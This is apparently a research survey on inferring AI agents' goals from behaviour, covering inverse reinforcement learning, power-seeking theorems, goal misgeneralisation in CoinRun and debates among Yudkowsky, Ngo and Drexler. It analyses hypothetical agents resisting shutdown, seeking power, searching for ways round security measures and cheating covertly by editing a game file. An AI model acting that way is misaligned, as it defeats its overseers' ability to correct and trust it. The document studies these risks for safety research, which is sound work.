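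Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers a goal from behaviour has to add what they call normative assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts as approximately rational. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they evidently share many of these assumptions.

### An agent that cheats one time in ten

Even a single choice shows how much depends on the division. Suppose a game-playing program has access to the file that stores the board. In each game it can leave the file alone (A) or edit it (B), and over thousands of games it chooses A 90 per cent of the time.

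A standard model of an imperfect agent, and one of those studied by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, is the Boltzmann-rational policy. It makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value). For a single choice between A and B, the odds of A are exp(βΔR), where ΔR is the reward of A minus that of B. The number β measures competence. At zero the agent chooses at random, at high values it nearly always takes the better option, and at negative values it favours the worse one. (Skalse and colleagues consider only positive values.)

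A 90 per cent share means odds of 9 to 1, so βΔR = ln 9, or about 2.2. The behaviour determines this product but not its two factors. The program may be a noisy agent that prefers to play fair, with β = 2.2 and ΔR = 1. It may be a perverse agent that prefers to cheat but usually picks the option it likes less, with β = −2.2 and ΔR = −1. Or it may make no errors and intend to cheat in a tenth of its games, perhaps because cheating more would attract attention. This goal concerns the whole run of games, since an optimal agent that cared about each game separately would mix the two options only if it was indifferent between them.

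| | Leaves the file alone now | With β raised by 2.2 | With perfect competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, prefers fair play | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Perverse, prefers cheating | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Intends to cheat in a tenth of games | 90% | 90% (no errors to remove) | 90% |

Most people would dismiss the perverse agent, and usually they would be right, but for reasons that don't come from the data. The third possibility isn't far-fetched. A developer could try to tell the three apart by making the program slightly more competent and watching whether the figure moves towards 99, towards 50 or not at all. But this works only if the change raises competence without changing the goal, and to check that, the developer would already need to know which part of the program's behaviour came from its goal.

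### What observation can settle if the planner is known

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming a planner. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Even then, they found that a large set of rewards would explain it, including a reward of zero everywhere. They suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't show that the agent has that reward.

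Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly how much remains open. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known β, behaviour in one environment determines the reward except for two kinds of change. One of them, potential shaping, replaces R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where action a leads from state s to s′, γ is again the discount for delay, and Φ is any function that assigns numbers to states (and zero to final ones). The agent receives a bonus for entering a state and pays it back on leaving. This is harmless for predicting a more capable agent, because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment.

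The other kind of change shifts reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same, and it can change which policy is optimal in a new environment. For example, a robot in a test building can stay where it is, for a reward of 0, or open a door and end the episode. Behind the door is a storeroom half the time and a kitchen half the time. One reward function gives 1 for reaching either room. Another gives 5 for the storeroom and −3 for the kitchen. Both average 1, so the robot opens the door equally often under either. In a new building where the door always leads to the kitchen, the optimal policy opens the door under the first reward function but not under the second.

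Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward that fits all behaviour in the first environment can have any average value in the second, for every action whose consequences differ between the two. The theorem requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, as they do in the example, and not only on the present state and the action. It shows that an agent's behaviour in the old building is compatible with almost anything in the new one, but not that the agent will behave wildly there. Predicting what the agent will do in the new building therefore requires information beyond its behaviour in the old one.

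Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that ambiguity about an agent's reward can be resolved by watching the agent pursue the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. They assumed that the agent trades reward against a measure of randomness in its choices, which is closely related to the Boltzmann model. Watching the robot from the test building in a building with more kitchens would reveal its reward for the kitchen.

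*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) made this more practical. Its algorithm first collects expert demonstrations of a task in each available environment, then collects more wherever they would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transfers equally well. The paper also proves a bound on how badly the result can do in any of the available environments.

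These successes show that the ambiguity about rewards can often be resolved. But Villin and colleagues assume that the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness, and that the reward depends only on state and action, through features known in advance. (If the assumed randomness is wrong, they can still bound the error in proportion to how far the expert falls short of the optimum.) In the cheating example, the first assumption amounts to knowing that β = 2.2, which gives ΔR = 1. Without a known planner, observing a hundred environments is no better than observing one, because for any reward, some planner would still produce the observed behaviour in all of them.

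### Different ways to become more capable

Even if somebody settles what the chess robot's planner and reward are, engineers could improve the robot by giving it deeper search, more knowledge, time to reflect on its own aims, or new concepts. Different improvements might lead to different goals.

Deeper search seems the safest way to define a more capable version of an agent, but even then it is hard to say what belongs to the agent's goal. A chess robot that takes a pawn and loses its rook ten moves later may be unable to look that far ahead, or its goal may cover only the next few moves. A more capable version would save the rook in the first case and take pawns more efficiently in the second.

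Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* gives one example about knowledge and one about reflection. Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, but Doggo is really a simple robot without consciousness, and Alfred would stop wanting this if he knew. We could say that he only ever wanted a real puppy to be happy, so his goal would survive the discovery, or that he loved Doggo and the discovery would change his goal. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and pays to swap her holiday tickets accordingly. Carlsmith supposes that on reflection she would rank New York first and Los Angeles last. But she could make her preferences consistent by giving up any one of the three, and each choice would make a different city her favourite.

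The order of the improvements may also matter. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist with full information would have read it. She might call its effect brainwashing before she reads it and insight afterwards. Two copies of her who eventually read all the same books may still end up with different values because one of them read this novel first.

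These difficulties are much smaller for a machine that stores its goal separately from everything else. Carlsmith describes a paperclip-maximising robot with a "utility function slot" in which programmers have written its goal. However much they increase the robot's knowledge and intelligence, it remains a paperclip maximiser as long as they don't change the slot.

### Goals that exist only on a small scale

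Richard Ngo has suggested that even a clearly represented goal may not extend to every level of power. In his example, an AI is rewarded for each maths problem it solves, and during training it can only think about the problems, not acquire resources. Its goal might be to solve maths problems by any means possible or to solve them by thinking, and nothing in the training distinguishes the two.

Ngo compares this with ordinary human aims. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make sure at least one arrives. Hardly anyone does, and not only because of the money. Most people are trying to get a coffee, not to maximise the probability of having one, and it doesn't occur to them to extend the aim beyond its usual setting. Similarly, if Ngo wants to put a cup on a table and finds he would first have to bring about world peace, he will shrug and give up. He thinks such goals are defined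 only within reasonable boundaries.

If he is right, there may be no fact about what some agents would do with unlimited power, just as the rules of chess do not settle who wins on an infinite board. It would then be wrong to conclude that such an agent has a dangerous goal hidden by its weakness.

One reader objected that the difference lies in the degree of agency. A system that tries to prove a theorem by thinking might have the same goal as one that first seizes power to build a bigger computer, with the second considering larger and more varied plans. On that view, the second system is the more capable version of the first, whereas on Ngo's view it has a different goal. Ngo conceded that being small in scale is partly a matter of how an agent thinks about its goal. This makes goals even harder to separate from competence, because teaching the first system to consider more kinds of plan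 may both change its goal and make it more capable.

Ngo also doesn't think that small-scale goals will stay small. Humans evolved in small groups, yet some now try to influence the whole world over centuries. An agent that was always rewarded for gathering resources in a small simulated world might learn the goal of gathering as many resources as possible. Developers will also want systems that can do long-term jobs, such as running a company, so they will encourage larger-scale goals. Ngo was quite unsure whether training would produce small-scale or large-scale goals by default.

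### The same dispute about people

Philosophers had a similar argument decades earlier about what is good for a person. On full-information accounts, what is good for her is roughly what she would want for herself if she completely understood her situation and the lives open to her. These accounts appeal for the same reason as a limit definition, because they remove errors without telling anyone what to want. Sobel attacked them in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), as did Connie Rosati a year later.

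Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, describes two objections. The first is that a person may have no reason to care what her fully informed self wants. The informed self needs empathy to understand how the person's frankness hurts her friends. If the person herself has no empathy, the informed self's advice may mean as little to her as a chocolate lover's recommendation means to someone who hates chocolate. The second is that there may be no such self. Fully appreciating a life of sympathy or a life of deliberate obtuseness requires being a certain sort of person, unlike appreciating a flavour of ice cream. A self that could appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it had no personality left with which to prefer one.

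Norlin replies that Rosati has found serious difficulties in imagining such a person but has not shown that one is impossible. He adds that her objections apply only to someone who knows *everything* about their own options. An account based on what a person is capable of knowing might avoid these objections. Extreme idealisations generally have the same problem. The further the imagined improvement goes beyond what the agent could undergo while remaining recognisably itself, the less the result depends on the agent.

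In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines, and cannot explain why in terms the present Joe understands. Carlsmith could become galaxy Joe by learning enough, but is not sure whether that makes galaxy Joe an authority or an alien. He also asks what an ant or a rock would value if it had full information. Somebody could build a galaxy-sized mind starting from an ant, but we would learn little about the ant from that mind's opinions.

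Letting people choose their own method of idealisation doesn't solve this. They may be torn about the method too, and a method that brainwashes them can leave them convinced that it was the right one.

Philosophers want to know which idealised self a person should defer to, so they need a reason to favour one. But someone worried about an AI wants to know what it will do, so the relevant improvement is whichever one its developers will make, however arbitrary. A definition based on retraining can simply specify that improvement.

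### Looking inside the agent

The results about planners and rewards consider only how an agent's observations map to its actions. Looking inside the agent can give more evidence about its goals, as Armstrong and Mindermann show with a poker hand. Alice holds a full house, which beats anything Bob could have except four tens. Four tens are unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because the cards make four tens unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. Both explanations fit her call, even though the two goals are opposites in this hand.

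Now suppose that Alice is a program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. We can tell from the code which goal she has, and so what she would do if she were better informed. If she could see Bob's cards, the first version would call when she had the better hand and the second when she had the worse one.

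This depends on knowing that a variable called "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. The variables in a trained network have no such names. Armstrong later pointed out that someone can know every step of an algorithm and still have several ways to label its parts as beliefs, preferences and a mechanism for choosing actions. Favouring simple labellings again leads to absurd ones, such as calling nearly the whole system the mechanism for choosing actions. He proposed adding assumptions about what preferences are like, for example that they change much more slowly than beliefs. He did not know whether a few such assumptions would be enough, or whether preferences and beliefs are too entangled in people to separate.

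A reader replied that people learn most concepts from labelled examples, without a definition. A new factory worker learns what it means for a machine to be "flooping" when a colleague points it out, and could learn "wants to take a walk" the same way. This answer works well for everyday predictions but is less helpful for a vastly more capable agent, because concepts learned from examples are least reliable in cases unlike those examples.

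### Goals that make a policy look clever

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, has proposed a test that rejects the absurd pairs without any labels. She asks whether a simple goal explains a policy that is hard to produce. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are beliefs ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that serves U at least as well satisfies

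C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

Here C measures complexity, including a program's length and the computing time and memory it needs. D measures how far the beliefs ζ depart from a standard starting point ζ₀. The inequality therefore means that nobody can serve the goal as well with a program only slightly more complex than the goal and beliefs.

A strong chess robot passes the test if its goal is taken to be winning, because that goal takes little code to state and is hard to achieve. It fails if the goal is losing, because a program that moves at random would lose more reliably. It also fails if the goal is to do whatever it already does, because that reward is as complex as the robot's policy. An empty goal fails too, because any trivial program would satisfy it equally well.

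Kosoy presented this in opposition to Armstrong's thesis. Armstrong could fairly answer that preferring goals that make an agent look clever is itself a normative assumption. But this assumption is reasonable and much more general than a list of human biases. Kosoy's aim was also close to the question here. She wanted to observe a policy that is optimal for a limited amount of computation and produce one that is optimal for the same goal with more computation.

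She has not shown that this is possible in general. She conjectured that if two goals both explain a sufficiently intelligent agent, then perfect pursuit of one would also serve the other almost perfectly, but later said she thought her formal statement was false and that another version might work. The test also doesn't identify a goal for the program that cheats one time in ten. "Never edit the file", "always edit it" and "edit it in a tenth of games" are all trivial programs, so the behaviour doesn't look clever under any of the three goals.

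### Partial answers

For some agents, the question may have no answer. There can be a fact about what a more capable version would do for a paperclip robot with a slot that holds its goal, but not for an ant. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) distinguishes which goal a system is optimising from how far it is optimising any goal at all, and cites earlier work that computes the probability that a system is an "agent" or "just a device". Trained networks may lie anywhere between the two. Ngo doubts that the idea of an explicitly represented goal is clear enough to classify them, and asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly.

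A vague question can still have a useful answer if the different ways of making it precise agree. Carlsmith notes that there are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes. His possible idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, but he doubts that many of them would want to eat as many bricks as possible. In the cheating example, the three readings agree on nothing at perfect competence. If we assume that the program isn't perverse, the two remaining readings both imply that it will cheat in at most a tenth of games. Which reading is correct therefore matters to a buyer who can't tolerate any cheating, but not to one who can accept that rate.

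Agreement among *most* readings is weaker evidence, because it depends on how one counts them. Ben Garfinkel has similarly criticized some classic arguments about AI risk, arguing that even if most possible agents with large-scale goals would behave badly, it doesn't follow that people are likely to build one of them. The same applies to possible improvements of a single agent. Nearly all of them might make the chess robot drug the tea, but it won't do so if its developers only ever let it search more chess moves.

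## What models of perfectly rational agents tell us about trained systems

Theorists often start with a perfectly rational agent instead of asking what a particular robot would become if someone improved it. It is much easier to prove things about such an agent than about a neural network. Whether the results also hold for neural networks depends on which assumptions each proof needs.

### Expected utility and AIXI

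The standard model of a rational agent is the expected-utility maximiser. It has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and beliefs about how likely each outcome is after each action. It always takes the action with the highest average utility. Suppose a courier robot values an on-time delivery at 10, a slightly late one at 7 and a failed one at 0. One route is on time in 80 per cent of cases and otherwise fails, which averages 8. Another is always slightly late, which averages 7, so the robot takes the first route.

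The model is popular partly because the statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. Francene's preferences among three cities violate one of these conditions because they run in a circle.

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed, adds a rule for where the beliefs come from. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives more weight to shorter programs. Its policy is

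π* = argmax over π of Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) R(π, q)

Here q ranges over programs that take in the agent's actions and output its observations and rewards, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and R(π, q) is the total reward that policy π would collect over a fixed period if q were the environment. A program of 100 bits therefore gets eight times the weight of one of 103 bits. As AIXI gathers experience, it discards programs that would have produced different observations. Nobody can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever finish.

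In *unbounded analysis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the view that AI could threaten human survival, uses the history of computer chess to defend studying such impossible machines. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could play chess, because a position does not determine the next move the way the figures in a sum determine its answer. In 1950, Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the whole tree of legal moves. No computer could run it, and Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, but Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what the task consisted of. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who cannot write a program for a task even with unlimited computing power is still confused about the task. He values AIXI as the first completely specified agent whose aims people could show to be wrong, since its formula contains a reward signal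 but nothing about what people meant by it.

He also lists the ways this kind of analysis goes wrong. Nobody can run the program, so mistakes are easier to miss, and a theorist may assume away the hard part. For example, the question of how an agent could trust an improved successor becomes trivial if the agent can simulate the successor exactly. But the agent then has to be bigger than its successor, which excludes the case of interest.

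AIXI, a formal model of a perfectly rational agent, places the agent outside its world, with only observations and rewards coming in and actions going out. It therefore cannot properly represent an anvil falling on the computer that runs it, and according to Yudkowsky nobody knows how to fix this even with unlimited computing power. A trained network runs on hardware that people can switch off, copy or alter. AIXI is a poor guide to how the network would treat those possibilities, which is a large part of what people worry about.

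### The omnipotence test

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky also uses an impossible agent as a standard for engineers. He asks programmers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly. If the code would then do harm, he counts that as a bug, however weak the AI is now. He compares the bug to a fault in rocket software that would make the engines explode if four planets lined up, which he says NASA would fix even if no such alignment were due for a century.

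He gives two reasons. First, programmers cannot be confident about what an advanced AI will be unable to find out or do, so its safety should not depend on their guesses. Second, a failure in an absurd case usually means that the program handles some general case wrongly. For example, an AI that searches for ways around its security measures is defective even if the search finds nothing.

The test is less demanding than it sounds, because the AI is allowed to stop and does not have to use unlimited power well. If programmers plan to watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button, they must be faster than the gains. Yudkowsky would prefer an AI that detects the gain itself and pauses until somebody approves. Similarly, an AI that may carry out only approved kinds of plan does nothing strange when new options appear, whereas a list of forbidden plans fails at the first bad plan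 that nobody listed. Estimates of what the AI can do are still useful as a second line of defence. For example, programmers might put the computer in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, in case an AI designed not to contact the outside world tries to.

The test suits a hand-written planner, because a programmer can read the code and work out what it would choose from a longer list of options. A trained network usually has no such list, so somebody has to decide what it would mean for the network to be omnipotent. This is the most extreme form of the difficulty described in the previous section. But following Yudkowsky's design advice does not require settling that question. The owner of the chess robot can make it stop whenever it detects that it has a new arm, without knowing what it would have done with the arm.

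### Counting the goals that favour staying on

The omnipotence test would matter less if few goals gave an agent reason to resist people or gather power. Turner, Smith and colleagues developed the first formal theory of how common such goals are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They assume a world with finitely many states, each with a reward, and an agent that can see the whole state and follows an optimal policy.

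"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward per step that an optimal agent can get from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been permanently shut down gets whatever reward that state has, which is 1/2 on average, so the state's power is 1/2. If the agent can instead choose between two states and stay in the better one, the power of its current state is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

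Turner and colleagues define what "most" reward functions favour by taking any reward function and listing every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. Suppose a robot can end up switched off, in a kitchen or in a storeroom, and the rewards for these states are 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

| Off | Kitchen | Storeroom | Highest reward | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Off | Storeroom |
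| 10 | 0 | 5 | Off | Kitchen |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Kitchen | Storeroom |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Kitchen | Off |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Storeroom | Kitchen |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Storeroom | Off |

In four of the six rows, a reward-maximising robot stays on. The theorem generalises this count to environments with the right symmetry, where one action can lead to a relabelled copy of every outcome of the other, and perhaps to more outcomes. This condition is easier to satisfy if the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, because then only the number of places it could settle in matters. Shutdown is one such place and rules out all the others. In the video game Pac-Man, dying at once leads to a single "game over" screen, while surviving leads to thousands of possible endings. Many of those endings are later deaths, so the theorem implies only that most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately.

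Counting rearrangements treats them all as equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, though they think it may be hard to find ones that avoid the problem. The count also depends on how the theorist divides the world into states. If the model distinguished ten ways of being off and only two rooms, the same argument would favour being off. The theorem is about keeping options open, which an agent can do without taking options away from others. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

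### Replacing optimality

The last column of the table shows what a robot would do if it always chose the outcome with the *lowest* reward. It too stays on in four of the six rows. A robot that picked its final outcome at random would stay on two times in three. So the tendency to stay on cannot come from pursuing reward well.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, trace it to a property called retargetability, which they define for procedures whose decisions depend on an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. A procedure is n-retargetable away from shutdown if, for every setting that makes it choose shutdown, there are n rearrangements of that setting that make it choose something else, with no setting counted twice. At least n times as many settings therefore lead away from shutdown as towards it. For the robot in the table,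 n is 2. A device that switches itself off whatever its settings is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The decision procedure can be an entire training process, with the reward function as its setting and the trained policy's behaviour as its output. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, a well-known training method, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the items' rewards cannot redirect it to other rooms. A method that can explore three more rooms will fetch a sword from one of them if swords are worth more than keys. If keys are worth more, it may stay with the key in the first room, but swapping the two values makes it leave. At least as many reward settings therefore make it leave as make it stay.

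This result is more relevant to actual training than the first one, because the tendency belongs to a particular training method and appears only when the method is good enough. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better methods will generally be more retargetable, since a useful method is one that can teach many different tasks. They reason that present systems fail to resist shutdown because they cannot learn such complicated behaviour. That was a reasonable description of game-playing agents in 2022, but it is much less reassuring about systems that can carry out long plans on a computer.

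Several steps in extending the result from the game to the world remain unproved. Turner and Tadepalli do not see how to apply their theorem to worlds with infinitely many states that the agent observes only in part. They also speculate that training gives networks internal goals, and that different rewards would produce different goals. Turner had reservations about the word "reward" by then, and a footnote cites his essay on reward and warns that the paper uses "reward function" loosely for a trained agent's goals. The essay's argument undermines the most direct use of the 2019 theorem, which is to treat a trained network as an optimal policy for its reward. The 2022 theorem can still apply if changing the rewards changes what the trained network does, but that has to be checked for each training method. A network trained to imitate people, for example, has no reward to change.

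### Goals that fit the training

Training rules out many of the goals an agent could have. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only the goals that remain. It assumes that the agent learns a goal, in the form of a reward for each state, and that everything the agent does in training is optimal for that goal. Many goals usually meet this condition. In the training levels of the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

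Suppose a robot has trained in one building and then arrives in another, where it can accept being switched off or move among four rooms. The new building is cut off from every situation in training, so the robot's training behaviour doesn't depend on the rewards of the five new states (the four rooms and being off). Any rearrangement of those rewards therefore gives another goal that fits the training behaviour. The robot collects the reward for being off only once but can collect a room's reward repeatedly, so a goal that favours being off must give that state a higher reward than any room. Swapping its reward with that of any of the four rooms gives a goal that favours staying on. For every goal that favours being off, at least four therefore favour staying on. With n such rooms, the proportion that favours staying on is at least n/(n + 1), or 80 per cent here and 99 per cent with 99 rooms.

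The theorem assumes that the agent gives enough weight to future rewards and that no reward is negative. These assumptions can matter more than the number of rooms. Suppose the five rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.9, which makes staying in a room forever worth ten times as much as one visit. Being off is then best only if its reward is more than ten times that of the best room, which is true of one goal in 50,000. Now suppose the robot also receives a penalty for each step it runs, which engineers sometimes add so that robots finish quickly. If the penalty is larger than any room's reward, being off is always best.

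A more serious weakness is the assumption that training picks a goal at random from all those consistent with the training data. Because each state has its own separate reward, what the robot learned about the off switch in the old building doesn't affect how it values the one in the new building. Real networks respond to features that old and new situations share, such as the look of the switch or the words of an instruction. If they didn't, a network trained to recognise cats would fail on new photographs, since most ways of labelling them that are consistent with the training examples are wrong. The agent in CoinRun did learn an unintended goal, but one that had always gone along with the reward. Krakovna and Kramar would like others to relax the assumption of random choice, as well as the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all. Their proof does establish that good behaviour in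 training is compatible with a great many goals that would lead an agent to resist shutdown.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that a tendency to seek power may predict little even where it exists. Suppose one action would give an agent more money and another more allies. It may be that neither offers more power, in any sense of "power" that is useful for most goals. Such cases may be common. The paper argues that the tendency is more predictive if agents get opportunities for absolute or nearly absolute power. If so, it would help predict the behavior of a system close to Yudkowsky's omnipotent AI, but would be of little help with an office assistant.

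### What competence does determine

All of these results are about what *most* goals favour. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about every agent that does nearly as well as the best possible agent at any goal it is given, including goals with many steps. The behaviour of such an agent must contain an accurate model of its environment, in the sense that an observer can work out from its choices how likely each action is to have each result.

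In the proof, an observer offers the agent choices that resemble bets. For example, a robot might face a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The observer tells it to turn left or right and then push the door 50 times. If it turned left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it turned right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A competent robot turns right when k is small and left when k is large, and it switches at around k = 35. Since 35 is 70 per cent of 50, the observer can infer how often the door opens without testing it.

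The error in an estimated probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the greatest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For the door, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 7 percentage points of the truth. With n = 10,001 it is within 0.7. Rare events are an exception, because the error can be large compared with a small probability. An agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need a model at all. Richens and colleagues construct one that makes optimal choices about immediate results and would make the same choices whatever the probabilities were.

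Richens and colleagues assume a finite, fully observed environment and an agent that does not randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to partly observed environments, and reduces the range of goals that the agent must be good at. For agents that randomise, the proof requires δ to be below one half. Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

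The theorem takes goals as given, so we cannot use it to infer an agent's goals from its competence. Richens and colleagues compare their method, which derives a model from behaviour and a goal, with two familiar procedures: planning, which derives behaviour from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from behaviour and a model. The robot at the door would be equally good at keeping it shut if asked, so we cannot tell from its competence which of the two it would do unasked. The theorem also does not show how the agent uses its model, or whether it uses it to plan.

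But this does answer part of the question about more capable versions of an agent. However the chess robot becomes good at the full range of long kitchen tasks, it will then contain accurate information about what happens in kitchens, including what happens to people who drink drugged tea. In principle, this information is enough to plan for *any* goal there. So, as Yudkowsky says, it would be unwise to rely on a competent robot's ignorance for safety.

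### Trains and dogs

In the 2022 podcast episode *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, host Daniel Filan asked Ngo what mistakes people make when they think about the best possible policy for a reward. Ngo thought two groups were making opposite mistakes. He considered the systems that Yudkowsky and his colleagues think about too idealised for insights about them to apply to the first AIs as capable as people. He called AIXI "kind of dubious" and compared the approach to designing a train by considering what happens to it near the speed of light.

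Ngo criticised researchers closer to machine learning for neglecting optimisation pressure, the push that training exerts towards whatever scores well. He thought many of their proposals block the most obvious route to a bad outcome but leave others open. One example was myopia, the idea of building agents that care only about immediate results. Ngo argued that if a system is highly competent at long tasks, something must have pushed it towards achieving long-term results, and he had not seen how to apply that pressure without making the agent care about those results. The short-sighted agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem are not a counterexample, because they only need to be competent one step ahead.

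Another example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries to serve a person's goal while uncertain what that goal is. Ngo did not see what makes such an AI aim at the person's goal. Its model of how people choose might do this, but the models he had seen were very simple, such as agents that make random errors. He wanted every proposal to identify the part that prevents the pressure from leading to bad outcomes.

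Filan defended reasoning about optimal systems, arguing that their properties can matter long before any system is optimal. If he can think of a strategy that an optimal system would use, a system at least as competent as he is can think of it too. And if the strategy would help with whatever training selects for, training will favour systems that use it.

Ngo replied that the key question is what such a system will want. He expected gradient descent on many examples to shape its motivations in a messy way, much as evolution and childhood shaped the gut feelings that influence human decisions. Filan took this to mean that training might never produce the worrying desires, even though a system that had them would score better. Ngo agreed and gave the example of dogs, which people have bred for a long time. In some abstract sense, the breeders' criteria would reward a dog that took over the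 world, but breeding has not pushed dogs' motivations in that direction, and nobody worries about it. Ngo hoped the same would be true of AI systems somewhat or even significantly more intelligent than people.

The dog example is weaker than it looks, because dogs couldn't take over the world even if they wanted to. No dog has ever gained anything from trying, so breeders have had nothing to reward. Filan's argument is about systems that can think of the strategy and might carry it out. The game-playing agents that never left the first room are in the same position as the dogs, and a better training method did change what they were rewarded for. Ngo's point about motivation still holds, though, because a system can understand a strategy without having any goal that the strategy serves. Filan's argument is strongest when the strategy occurs in training and is reinforced, or when the system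 already has a goal that the strategy would serve. That the optimal policy would use the strategy doesn't imply either condition.

### Intelligence that is not an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler objects to the assumption these models start from. He argues that most studies of very advanced AI treat it as a mind inside a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He thinks it is more useful to see AI as a collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, which can include developing new services. On this view, agents are one kind of product among others, and AI can keep improving without an agent in charge.

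Drexler argues that a system composed of rational agents need not maximise any utility function itself. For example, each shop on a street may pursue its own profit without the street as a whole having a goal. He also notes that trivial agents can easily satisfy the usual conditions of rationality. We therefore learn very little about a system from calling it an expected-utility maximiser until someone specifies the utility function. Ngo came to a similar view after he and others tried hard to work out Yudkowsky's technical argument about utility functions. He concluded that there was no precise argument yet, and that Yudkowsky was using utility functions to point towards a future theory of intelligence and agency.

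Translation is Drexler's main example of how a system can have broad knowledge but a narrow task. Knowing more about the world makes a translator better, but it does not need any goal for the world. This is consistent with the theorem about world models, which shows that broad competence requires knowledge but does not show that a system with that knowledge will have broad goals.

Drexler's alternative describes how people could build advanced AI as a collection of services, but they may build it differently. Since 2019 developers have put a great deal of effort into single models that act as general-purpose agents. Drexler also warns that AI services could help people develop dangerous agents, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a collection of services need more study. Turner and Tadepalli's work suggests checking whether somebody can redirect the whole collection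 towards a different outcome by changing one objective. If so, the argument from retargetability may apply to the collection, even if no single part of it is an agent.

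## Defining objectives and capabilities by retraining

An experiment can settle whether somebody can redirect a system by changing one objective. The experimenter changes the objective, retrains the system and observes what it does. A retraining definition uses this kind of experiment to define what a claim about goals or abilities means. The definition is complete once it specifies what stays fixed, what changes and what to measure afterwards.

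### A coin at the end of the level

These details matter a lot in CoinRun, the game with the moved coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents can cope with levels they have never seen. The player starts at the far left of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the player, and only the coin gives a reward. A level ends when the player dies, gets the coin or has used 1,000 time steps. A program generates the levels, so there are always new ones. With enough levels and time, existing algorithms learn to play all of them almost optimally.

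Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random place the player could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Training runs that started from different random numbers gave the same result, so it was not a fluke of one network.

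Running to the end of the level is compatible with several goals. The coin had always been next to the wall that closes each level, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

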